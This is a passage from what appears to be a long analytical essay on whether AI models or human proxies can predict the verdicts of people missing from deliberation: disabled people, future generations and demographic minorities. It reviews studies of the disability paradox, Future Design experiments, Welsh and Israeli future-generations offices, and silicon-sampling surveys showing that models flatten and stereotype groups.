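Errors about individuals cancel out in a total only if equal numbers of wrong guesses go in each direction. Suppose 80% of a group would refuse the life-extension treatment, and a proxy guesses each person's verdict correctly 68% of the time, whether that person would refuse or accept. The proxy would report that 61% would refuse, because there are many more refusers than accepters to misjudge. That 19-point error is far larger than the 3-point error that would make a predictor worse than the American electorate.

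Some researchers trust proxies more. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, call caregivers a reliable proxy when people with Down syndrome can't give feedback themselves, and cite studies in which caregivers filled in quality-of-life questionnaires. But a caregiver who knows whether someone is in pain or has friends may not know their politics.

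### The disability paradox

People who know only the diagnosis err more predictably than relatives, who know the person. They think life with a disability is worse than disabled people say it is. Gerhart and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, asked emergency-care staff to imagine having a severe spinal injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, but 92% of people who had such an injury said they were. The survey could not include people who had died of their injuries, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 74 percentage points.

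Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) named the pattern in *The Disability Paradox*. They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54% of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. People who rated their lives highly often spoke of finding a balance between body, mind and spirit. Those who gave lower ratings tended to mention pain, fatigue and loss of control, so it would be just as wrong to assume every disabled person is content.

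Researchers disagree about what these ratings mean. Outsiders may be wrong because they picture the loss and forget the rest of a person's day. Or disabled people may have lowered their expectations, so that "good" no longer means what it did before. Lucas (2007) followed people in Germany and Britain from before they became disabled until years afterwards, and found that their satisfaction with life fell and, on average, largely stayed down. This is evidence against complete adaptation, but it doesn't show that outsiders are right, because a person can be less satisfied than before and still think life is well worth living.

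A system that predicts current opinion doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a person's verdict is their own whether or not they have adapted. The dispute becomes dangerous when a builder tries to improve on people's opinions. If a builder who shares Neuman's worry about adapted preferences removes a disabled person's contentment as a distortion, the system may be left with an outsider's opinion of that person's life. It could then predict that people with spinal injuries would turn down fifty more years of life, when most of them might want those years very much.

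### What models learn from other people's accounts

A language model could make the outsiders' mistake even if nobody intended it. It learns from text, and people who are not disabled write much of the text about disability, including charity appeals and news stories about tragedy. A model told to answer as a person with paralysis may reproduce what others imagine paralysis to be like. Research reviewed in *Beyond Keywords* (2025) suggests that a model's default persona often follows able-bodied norms too. Training a model to avoid offence can push its answers the other way, towards cheerfulness.

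There is evidence of both errors. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) describes a study in which models including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 filled in questionnaires as disabled people. The invented respondents had less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction. Disabled people do have lower incomes on average, so some of this may be accurate.

In their own experiment, Bombieri and colleagues had three models write social media posts as people with disabilities such as blindness, autism and depression. They used software that rates emotion and looks for signs of depression to compare these with posts by disabled Reddit users. The models' posts were much more positive than the Reddit posts and often left out the hardships that real users described. The models also linked careers and entertainment more with people when the prompt didn't mention a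 disability. The three models are now old. People may also be especially likely to post on Reddit when they need help, so disabled people are probably happier on average than the Reddit posts suggest.

The models thus portrayed disabled people as too cheerful in a social media post and apparently too unhappy in a questionnaire. A builder can't correct for that by making every answer happier, because the direction of the error seems to depend on the form of the question. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models on paired questions, with and without a mention of disability. The answers were more negative, more stereotyped and more often factually wrong when the question mentioned a disability.

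Software did the scoring in both experiments, and fewer studies have asked disabled people. In the most recent, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled participants compared GPT-4o's comments on ableist language with comments by trained members of the disability community. They agreed with both equally often but preferred the AI's, which they found more consistent and easier to read. They also valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human comments. This is a good result for the AI, but identifying ableist language is easier than predicting how a person would vote.

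Wu and colleagues tested AI personas of people with Down syndrome, but the judges were ten caregivers and professionals. They also built a stereotype detector, which scored 99% on stereotypes about Down syndrome. But the test set included only 34 Down syndrome examples, and GPT-4 had written most of the Down syndrome examples overall, so the score may partly reflect how well the detector recognises GPT-4's phrasing.

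*Disability Across Cultures* (2025) has a better design. Disabled people in the United States and India scored the same online comments for prejudice as the models did. The researchers found their Hindi-speaking participants through disability organisations and personal contacts as well as social media, which probably reached people an online survey panel would miss.

The closest study to a test of how models portray disabled people is an older one, *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* Gadiraju and colleagues (2023) had 56 disabled people try out a chatbot and discuss its answers in focus groups. They found little open abuse but many subtle stereotypes, such as disabled people who exist to inspire others. Today's models may do better. To find out whether they can predict disabled people's verdicts, researchers would have to ask disabled people about something like the life-extension treatment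 and compare their answers with the models'.

Some tool designers have decided not to imitate disabled people. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) describes a tool that helps designers think about neurodivergent users, such as autistic people. It shows them an editable list of assumptions about how someone might use a screen, instead of speaking as that person. The paper says that such a simulation is not "surrogate participation", and cites evidence that exercises in which people pretend to be disabled can lower their opinion of disabled people's abilities.

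### Helping people speak for themselves

The case for using AI to help disabled people is much stronger when it conveys their own words. Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, implanted electrodes in the brain of a man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. As he tried to speak, software turned his brain signals into text, with the help of a language model that favoured likely word sequences. The system got up to 97.5% of words right, and he used it to talk with his family and friends. Cai and colleagues (2024) tested a less invasive aid, in which people with ALS typed abbreviations with their eyes and a language model expanded them into sentences. Two users typed 29% to 60% faster than with their usual method.

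These aids also make predictions, but the user sees each one and can reject it. This gives the user, sentence by sentence, something like the control a citizen has over an AI representative. That control weakens when correcting a sentence takes several minutes of eye movements, because a tired user may accept one that is only roughly right. The chair of a public hearing could reduce that pressure by allowing extra time.

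Some people can't easily reject a guess made on their behalf, so someone has to check who is really speaking. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand while they type. Researchers tested it in the 1990s by showing the helper and the typist different pictures, and the typed answer usually named the picture the helper had seen. The helpers had believed the words were not theirs. The same test would work on an AI aid. A researcher could show the user something the model can't know about and check whether the aid conveys the user's answer.

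## Future generations: predictions that nobody can check

People who have not been born can't give the right answer that the two-picture test needs. They would live with the life-extension treatment for longer than most people now alive, and no invitation, interpreter or payment can bring them to a hearing. Prediction therefore looks most attractive for this group, but the decision affects which people will exist to judge it and may affect the values they judge it by.

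### Which future people

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit set out what he called the non-identity problem. It goes roughly like this:

1. A person grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If the parents had conceived a few months later, they would have had a different child.
2. A major policy changes whom people meet and when they have children. After enough generations, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy.
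3. Suppose the policy leaves those people with hard lives that are still worth living. It hasn't made them worse off, because without it they would not have lived at all.
4. Yet choosing that policy still seems wrong.

Parfit looked for a principle that could condemn the policy even if it made nobody worse off, rather than concluding that people today may do as they like. He admitted that he had not found a fully satisfactory principle.

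In practice, anyone building a predictor has to choose which future population it should represent, because the decision about the treatment affects who will be born. This is a separate question from how many votes each future person should get. A couple who expect fifty more healthy years might have children later, or have more or fewer of them. Within a few generations, allowing the treatment and banning it would lead to two populations with hardly anyone in common, probably of different sizes. Unlike the Catholics Burke wrote about, who existed whether or not they had the vote, "the people of 2150" are not yet a definite group. Counting only the people who will actually exist doesn't help, because who they are depends on the decision, and counting both populations gives a say to people who will never live.

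The problem doesn't determine what future people would say. Someone whose parents met because of a war can still condemn the war, and someone who exists because of the treatment could still think the law should have forbidden it.

### When either choice would win approval

Suppose the government allows the treatment. By 2150, people plan for lives of about 140 years, change careers at 70 and know their great-great-grandparents. They see dying at 85 much as people now see dying at 50, and 80% of them say the government was right to allow the treatment.

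Now suppose it bans the treatment. People in 2150 think of 85 years as a full life. They expect to run companies and ministries in their forties, and they are glad they don't have to wait for a 120-year-old boss to retire. In this case, 75% say the ban was right.

These figures are invented but plausible, and a perfect predictor would report both. The government could then cite future approval for whichever option it already preferred. It can't choose between the options by noting that 80% is more than 75%, because the two figures come from different people with different upbringings. A government could probably have raised either number by teaching its policy more thoroughly in schools. Neuman's worry about adapted preferences doesn't help to choose between the options either, since both populations have adapted to the world they grew up in.

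The treatment would also affect the result by changing who is still alive. Suppose that of 1,000 people born in 2040, 600 take it and approve of it, while 400 refuse it and think it should be illegal. By 2150, nearly all of the 400 would be dead and many of the 600 would be alive and healthy. Approval among the living members of this group would have risen from 60% to almost 100% without anybody changing their mind.

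Not every decision has this problem. A predictor that could forecast the verdict after each choice would find one of four patterns:

| Verdict if the government allows the option | Verdict if it bans the option | What the forecasts support |
|---|---|---|
| It should have allowed it | It should have allowed it | Allowing it |
| It should have banned it | It should have banned it | Banning it |
| It should have allowed it | It should have banned it | Either choice, since each wins approval |
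| It should have banned it | It should have allowed it | Neither choice, since each leads to regret |

A plan to bury waste where it would poison wells probably belongs in the second row, because people will want clean water however they grow up. Life extension may well belong in the third row. If officials knew this, they could stop claiming that future generations were on their side, but they would still have to decide on other grounds.

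### What the human proxies can do

Some governments already have an official who speaks for future generations. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner under its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The Act requires public bodies to build sustainable development into their decisions, and the commissioner and the Auditor General oversee them (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*).

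The commissioner mostly advises and encourages. The office's strongest power is a formal review, in which a public body must give evidence and respond to the commissioner's recommendations but need not follow them. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, found that commissioners had used this power only twice in ten years. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, carried out both reviews and told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get action. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, said it was unclear whether the reviews themselves had changed anything. An economist who gave evidence compared the office's budget of £1.6 million a year with the nearly £30 billion public sector it is supposed to guide.

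Nobody can say with much confidence what the Act has achieved. The Auditor General found that it was changing conversations and some long-term planning, but not the whole system as intended. Several witnesses said they could not show that particular decisions were due to the Act, and Brexit and the pandemic disrupted many plans made in those years. Members of the public who spoke to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee often felt that officials ignored them. The committee wants the Welsh Government to consider letting the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales take public bodies to court. The commissioner's *Senedd for Future Generations* (2026) adds proposals for the new parliament itself.

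Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had a stronger version, the Commission for Future Generations, from 2001 to 2006, headed by Shlomo Shoham. According to the World Future Council (2016), which promotes policies for future generations, the commission could initiate bills. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) adds that the commissioner could examine any bill he thought might harm future generations and attach an opinion to it. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the World Future Council's view that the commission also had an informal veto. Delay alone can stop a bill when a parliament is short of time. Two researchers told the Welsh committee that the post was abolished after one term because of the commissioner's considerable powers, including the power to delay legislation.

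Hungary is somewhere in between. It created a separate parliamentary ombudsman for future generations in 2007, who dealt mainly with environmental complaints, and in 2012 it turned the post into a deputy position in its general human rights office.

Three offices are too few to establish that politicians tolerate a proxy for future generations only while it is weak, and other events in all three countries may also have affected what happened to the offices. But future generations can't vote to keep such an office, so it always depends on the goodwill of people whose plans it might obstruct. An AI that spoke for future generations would too.

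These officials look after future people's interests, as Burke thought a representative should, and don't have to estimate their verdict. They can protect clean rivers or limit public debt without knowing exactly who will benefit. Life extension is harder. A commissioner could warn that pensions would run out, but people disagree about whether a society of very long lives is good for those born into it. Children could also stand in for future generations. The Welsh committee thanked the young people in its focus groups for representing the views of future generations. These young people will live with today's decisions for longer than their parents, but they were born before those decisions and may think differently at 40.

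### The Future Design experiments

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested in Japan whether it helps to have someone in a group speak for people who come later. Groups of three students played a game in which each group stood for one generation. The first group could choose 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B) and divide the money among its members. Choosing A reduced the value of both options by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged. If every group chose B, each would earn 2,700 yen. If every group chose A, the first would earn 3,600 yen, the second 2,700, the third 1,800, and so on. Later groups could not reward or punish earlier ones.

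The researchers ran 12 lines of five deciding groups, with 180 students in total, and gave each group ten minutes to decide. In some lines, every group included a spokesperson who was told to negotiate on behalf of the groups that followed but was still paid from the current group's money. Of the 35 groups with a spokesperson, 21 (60%) chose the sustainable option, B, compared with 7 of the 25 groups (28%) without one.

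The spokespeople seem to have persuaded others as well. By the end of the discussion, 54% of their fellow group members favoured B, compared with 28% of students in groups with no spokesperson. But 10 of the 33 spokespeople whose final opinion was clear favoured A, the option that would take money from the people they were meant to represent. The spokespeople shared the present generation's pay, so they had a financial reason to favour A.

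Kamijo and colleagues point out that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want, and that participants had seen members of the later groups in the waiting room. The result might be weaker in groups larger than three. The main test also treats the 60 decisions as independent, even though each group could see what earlier groups in its line had chosen. Comparing whole lines is safer, and the difference is in the same direction. All seven lines with spokespeople made at least two sustainable choices, while three of the five without them made one or none.

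Later results have been mixed. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) reviews a decade of this work, most of it from Saijo's own research programme, also called Future Design. When researchers repeated the experiment in Dhaka, Bangladesh, the spokesperson made no difference. They then asked all three members of each group to imagine being in the next generation and decide what they would want the current one to do. Each member then chose again as a member of the current generation, and the group voted if the choices differed. *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2023) calls this "future ahead and back". In Nepal, researchers instead passed each group's reasons on to later generations.

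| Place and method | Sustainable choices without it | Sustainable choices with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kochi, Japan: a spokesperson | 28% | 60% |
| Dhaka: a spokesperson | About 30% | About 30% |
| Dhaka: everyone switches roles | About 30% | Over 80% |
| Nepal: recorded reasons | 64% | 85% |

The role switch also leads people to choose more sustainably when they decide alone. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), individuals made choices in 36 situations. Those who switched roles were 15.8% more likely to choose sustainably, according to *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

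Kuo and colleagues ran their own test on a real policy, using 950 valid responses to a 2021 online survey in Taiwan. They asked half of the respondents to imagine life as members of a future generation. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over a scheme without one by 11%. But nobody had to pay the tax they chose, and another study the paper cites found that the same kind of exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

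Some Japanese towns have used the method in planning. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes the first attempt, in which some residents spoke for future generations while the town made its long-term plans. Such workshops can raise problems that an ordinary meeting would miss, but the residents still rely on their own idea of the future. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* used the same kind of game with over 3,000 people in two studies, one of which compared Japanese and Chinese nationality. Participants chose more sustainably for future members of their own group than for outsiders.

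The experiments show that a proxy can make living people more generous towards later ones, at least in some places. They don't show that a proxy can tell what later people will think, because every later group in the game wants more yen and the proxy has nothing to find out. The spokesperson's job would be much harder if choosing A might lead later people to be glad they had less money. Saijo also says that his method is meant to change people's preferences, so a predictor trained on these discussions would learn from people whose preferences the exercise had already changed.

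### Testing a model on the past

Nobody today can score a forecast of public opinion in 2150, but a builder could test a model on years that have already passed. In a *retrodiction* test, the builder gives the model only data up to, say, 1980, asks it to predict public opinion in 2010, and compares the answer with surveys from 2010. If the model did well on many questions and periods, that would be evidence that it can predict how opinion changes across a generation.

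An early paper, *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim, 2023), tested an easier kind of prediction. It used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that has asked most of its questions only once or twice. The model combined information about the question, the respondent and the year to fill in answers for years when a question wasn't asked. If the survey asked a question in 1984 and 1990, a model filling in 1987 can use answers from before and after, whereas a forecast can use only earlier ones. The model also predicted answers to questions the survey had never asked, but did only modestly well. Predicting a verdict on life extension in 2150 would involve both difficulties, because the question hasn't been asked and there is no later data.

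A real forecasting test also has to keep the answer out of the model's training text. American support for same-sex marriage went from a small minority in the late 1980s to a clear majority thirty years later, and any recent language model has been trained on text about that change. Telling the model to ignore this is not a reliable fix. The builder would need a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date. Such a model has less to learn from, and the earlier the cutoff, the more its text comes from the sort of people who could get published. The builder also knows how history turned out, and might keep adjusting the model until it got the famous cases right. Someone independent should therefore choose the questions and cutoffs in advance and publish the failures too.

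Even then, a high score could mislead. Suppose opinion continues its earlier trend on 95 of 100 questions and reverses on 5. A model that extends every trend will predict the right direction 95% of the time but miss every reversal. The questions also aren't independent. If a society becomes more tolerant in general, dozens of correct answers about religion, marriage and race may come from predicting that one change.

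A better test case for life extension would be a technology that changed the people who judged it. IVF did this by producing children, grateful parents and a new idea of what was normal. A builder could train a model on text from before the first IVF birth in 1978 and have it forecast opinion a generation later. This would at least test whether the model could predict how opinion moves in response to a technology, but only for the history in which IVF went ahead. Countries that restricted IVF would offer some comparison, though their citizens could still read about healthy IVF babies elsewhere or travel for treatment.

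### When the predictor affects the values it predicts

A model that passed all these tests would have predicted the views of people it couldn't influence, since a model built in 2026 can't affect what people thought in 2010. But an AI system could influence the people whose approval it predicts if it designs the life-extension treatment, advises parliament on whether future people will approve, and then spends decades teaching their children and answering their questions.

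Suppose an AI system forecasts that 80% of people in 2100 will approve of a treatment, and parliament allows it on that basis. Children learn about the treatment from the same system, which describes it as a success because that is what the system predicted. In 2100, 80% approve. The forecast was accurate, but that isn't evidence that the system had discovered anything about future people, because it helped form their opinion. If the system had forecast regret instead, parliament would have banned the treatment, and nobody could have found out whether the forecast was right. Both outcomes can occur without anyone intending to manipulate the public.

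Past success therefore can't validate this kind of prediction, however many decades it covers. Parents, churches, wars and newspapers changed people's values in the past, and a model can learn those patterns. But it has no examples of a society whose members live to 140 and get much of their advice from the system that predicts their verdict. A government could reduce that system's influence on people's views by keeping the forecaster separate from the systems that teach and advise them, although systems that learned from the same text might still push in the same direction.

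An AI can support more limited claims with ordinary evidence. It could forecast how many jobs would open up each year or what pensions would cost, and builders can test these forecasts against past changes in lifespan and retirement age. It could also show officials when a decision belongs in the third row of the table above, if its forecasts for both choices held up under different assumptions. But claiming to know the verdict of "future generations" on life extension would require evidence from both futures, and only one will happen.

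Parliament could avoid relying on that claim by making its decision temporary. A law that expired after 20 years would let people who are now children, and some who are not yet born, give their own verdict. The method used in Nepal suggests that writing down the reasons for the first decision, addressed to those people, would make it more considerate. They would still be judging a world that the first decision had shaped, and they couldn't undo all of its effects. Ending a ban would not bring back the people who had died under it. If the law had permitted treatment instead, millions of treated people would still have decades to live after the permission ended.

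## Survey tests of how well models predict each group's opinions

Predictions about living people, unlike those about the people of 2150, can be checked against what they actually say. Researchers usually do this by having a model answer an existing survey in the role of its respondents, then comparing its answers with theirs. Models often come fairly close to the average opinion of a whole country, but they do worse on particular groups, including several minorities that real deliberations also tend to miss.

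### Building and scoring a simulated respondent

The usual method goes by the name of silicon sampling and has four steps:

1. Take a real survey respondent and list some traits, such as age, sex, education and religion.
2. Write a prompt that tells a language model to answer as a person with those traits.
3. Add a question from the survey with its answer options, and record which one the model picks.
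4. Repeat this for many respondents and add up the answers.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used a typical prompt, which told the model that the year was 2020 and that a researcher from a Singapore institute had come to visit. The prompt then described the respondent by 14 traits, including job, home language and parents' education.

The most common score is the difference between the real and simulated percentages. If 60% of real respondents and 52% of simulated ones say yes, the error is 8 points. For questions with more than two options, researchers often use the *total variation distance*, the share of simulated answers that would have to change to make the two sets of percentages match. It runs from 0 to 1, so the 8-point error above would be 0.08.

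A simulator can predict a whole population's opinion perfectly and still make large errors about groups within it. Suppose a minority makes up 30% of a country and 90% of its members support some option, compared with 35% of the majority. National support is then 51.5%. A simulator that predicted 75% support among the minority and 41.4% among the majority would get the same national figure, so checking only that figure would not reveal either error.

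A simulator can also predict a group's level of support correctly but misidentify the members who would refuse. For instance, it might report 90% support but attribute the refusals to people who are in favour. Scoring predictions about individuals can mislead too. If 90% of the minority are in favour, a simulator that predicts support from every member gets an excellent score of 90% despite being wrong about everyone who would refuse.

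Which score matters depends on the use. An aggregation rule that counts votes on one question needs only the right percentages. But prediction was proposed as a way to estimate the verdict of each person with standing, and a correct total does not answer someone who disputes the verdict attributed to her.

### The first results

Argyle and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 short descriptions of American survey respondents and had it predict each person's vote. They argued that, with the right description, a model could reproduce the attitudes of distinct groups of people. But voting was an easy test, because the descriptions included the respondent's party, and most Republicans vote for Republican candidates.

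In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with people's answers to 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The models' opinions were closer to those of some groups than others, and people over 65 and widowed people were among the worst represented.

Bisbee and colleagues found in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) that simulated respondents varied too little. Bisbee told Mother Jones that the simulated data got the average Democrat and the average Republican about right. It also showed that Black respondents were more likely than white ones to be Democrats, but it missed people with unusual views for their group. He said it made the country look more polarised than it is, and attributed this to the partisanship of text on the internet.

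So a simulation can make the members of each party too similar and the parties too different. For other groups, it can make the differences too small. Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found that differences between groups collapsed. A working draft by Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) suggests how both could happen. The models they tested relied heavily on partisan stereotypes, with much less evidence that they used a respondent's other traits accurately. They predicted rarer subgroups poorly, and their predictions could change dramatically when the same facts appeared in a different order in the prompt. Such a simulation would probably misrepresent a minority whose views cut across party lines.

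### Which groups models get wrong

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether models describe a group as its members do or as outsiders do. They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would, such as a white participant answering as a Black person. The researchers then had four models play the same identities and measured whether each model's answers were closer to those of group members or those of outsiders.

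They used six measures of similarity and four models, which makes 24 comparisons for each question. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the model was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitation:

| Simulated identity | Question about life as a member of the group | Two political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
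| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The models' simulated answers for women and people aged 18 to 26 were also closer to outsiders' imitations than to the groups' own answers on just over half of the political comparisons. The models showed no such bias when judging whether a phrase was offensive, because neither real nor simulated answers differed much between groups.

The score for white people shows that models can portray a group as outsiders see it even when the group is neither small nor poor. Wang and colleagues suspect that white people rarely mention their own race, so that much of the text mentioning it comes from other people. But the effect was much weaker on political questions, which are closer to a verdict on a new technology. The groups with poor scores on both kinds of question were non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 answered a question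 about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of the border. Other models have similarly reduced disabled people to their disability.

Those models date from 2023. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested five newer ones on 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. When the models wrote self-descriptions, simulated non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people used more stock words and resembled one another more, while simulated men were among the most varied. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic people were not, compared with at most 0.8% for any other ethnic group.

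Prompts that conveyed ethnicity through a surname or a short mock interview produced fewer stereotypes than prompts that said "a Hispanic woman", and they brought answers to survey questions closer to those of real people. Larger models didn't do better, and one with 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) outperformed one with 70 billion.

According to Lam and colleagues, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that simulations in Singapore were more accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. About three quarters of Singapore's citizens are Chinese, so a critic of prediction would expect this pattern. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, distinguishes the risk that a simulation systematically misrepresents certain groups from the risk that its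 answers are generally invalid. A low average error rules out only general invalidity.

### Too little disagreement

Lam, Voo and Ma ran their own test with GPT-5.4, a much more recent model. They took 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, and created 30 simulated versions of each. The survey asks how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The standard deviation in this table measures how widely answers spread around their average:

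| Act | Real average | Simulated average | Real standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |

Across all 27 questions, the simulated averages were off by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful by the usual conventions of social science. But on a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, an error of that size would be 20 percentage points, far too large for predicting a close vote.

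The spread was worse, as the simulated Singaporeans' answers had only about 24% of the real standard deviation. On each of eight questions, they all gave the same answer. Asking the model the whole questionnaire at once saved a lot of money and worked slightly better on average, but the answers still varied too little. Simulated people gave exactly the same answer as their real counterparts about 40% of the time.

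Some of the spread in real people's answers may come from careless answering. Perhaps fewer Singaporeans approve of theft than the survey suggests, and a model that removes such noise does no harm. But careless answering can't explain the result on the death penalty, about which Singaporeans clearly disagree and their simulated versions hardly did.

The model also predicted agreement on one immigration question where real respondents tended to disagree. Asked whether immigration to Singapore gives asylum to persecuted refugees, real respondents averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), while simulated respondents averaged 1.76. Singapore has long had a policy of not accepting refugees, and residents presumably know this, but most writing about immigration concerns countries that do accept them. With little local text to draw on, the model may have answered as if the question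 were about those countries.

### The right percentages from the wrong people

Correct percentages on every question don't guarantee that the simulated people resemble real ones. Suppose a survey asks whether clinics may offer the life-extension treatment and whether public insurance should pay for it. Half of the respondents say yes to both, and half say no to both. In a simulation, half say yes only to the first question, and half say yes only to the second. Each question gets 50% support in both the survey and the simulation, but no simulated person has the same combination of views as any real respondent.

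This would matter if parliament offered a package in which clinics may provide the treatment and insurance pays for it. Half of the real public would support the package, but nobody in the simulation would. If the public voted on each question separately, it wouldn't matter.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this kind of failure. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point and found the distance from each real American to the most similar simulated one. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for distances between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated people match real people as well as another real sample would, and higher scores are worse.

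All six models tested scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A crude statistical method did better, at 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, even though it drew each answer independently from the real percentages, with nothing to make any one person's answers fit together. Some models kept producing typical people and left out unusual ones. Others produced combinations of answers unlike anyone's in the survey.

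The comparison favours the statistical method because it used the real answers that the models had to guess, so Kumagae and Kaneko treat it as a reference point rather than a competitor. Most of the models were also small and ran with little or no reasoning. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the survey about voting, roughly matching the crude method. But no model in any setting beat a slightly more sophisticated method that also reproduced how answers to pairs of questions were related.

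Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, also criticize tests that compare only percentages. They propose giving the model some of a respondent's answers and scoring how well it predicts that respondent's other answers. This is closer to what a predicted verdict needs, but it works only for people who have answered some questions, and the people missing from public hearings may be missing from surveys too.

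### Where the errors come from

Part of the problem is that language models learn from text, and people rarely state their race, gender or disability before writing an opinion on immigration. When a text does name a group, its writer may well be an outsider. Wang and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. People's names often appear with what they write, whatever the subject. With names, the simulated answers of Black men and women often moved towards those of real Black men and women, though not all the way. Names can't replace labels for non-binary people or people with impaired vision, because no names identify these groups.

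Flattening needs a further explanation. Wang and colleagues blame the way models train, which rewards them for producing the likeliest text. This seems incomplete. The standard training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If 70% of the relevant texts say yes and 30% say no, the average penalty is:

- −0.7 ln(0.7) − 0.3 ln(0.3) ≈ 0.61 for a model that gives yes a probability of 70%
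- −0.7 ln(0.99) − 0.3 ln(0.01) ≈ 1.39 for a model that gives yes a probability of 99%

The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real proportions, so this training should discourage overconfidence. The model can still mix subgroups' opinions together when the text doesn't say who is speaking. But something other than this training must explain why a simulated person gives the same answer nearly every time.

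In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trace much of this to a later stage, when developers train a model to follow instructions. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts.

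Simulated respondents behaved similarly. When the researchers asked the same simulated person the same Pew survey question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases. If 60% of people with a certain description would refuse the life-extension treatment, a model that always gives their most common answer produces a refusal rate of 100%.

Jang, Kim and Lee also followed a model called OLMo-2 through its training, because its developers have published every stage. On tasks like the A-and-B one, the average distance from the requested proportions rose from 0.24 before instruction training to 0.44 at the end. In another family of models, further training on text without instructions did not make the results worse. The models were already unreliable before instruction training, and instruction training made the problem worse.

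When GPT-4o played 100 people, its total variation distance from the real Pew results averaged 0.46. Asking it directly what percentage of Americans would choose each answer reduced the distance to 0.22. Choosing simulated people who matched the real respondents more closely made no difference. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions reduced the distance for the simulated people to 0.36 and made the estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans more accurate.

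The most accurate of these methods has the model predict the overall result of a poll rather than each person's answers. That might be enough for an aggregation rule, but nobody could then look up her own predicted verdict and object to it. And 0.22 is still a large error. Jang, Kim and Lee add that for a new population with no real answers, nobody can verify in advance how accurate the description is. People who don't take part in deliberation are often such a population.

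Other researchers still simulate individuals but try to make them more varied. Qin, Li and Cheng (2026) argue in *Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation* that simulations tend to collapse into an "average persona", and propose dividing the public into distinct segments before simulating it.

A builder can catch some errors without survey answers from real people. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) check whether a simulation is internally consistent. For example, if a model estimates that 40% of women and 60% of men find a post harmful, its estimate for the whole public must be between 40% and 60%. They also check whether the simulated opinions fit what the people concerned would expect. None of the nine models passed the full assessment on a task about content moderation and fact-checking. Passing wouldn't have proved much,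 because consistent estimates can still be wrong.

### More encouraging results

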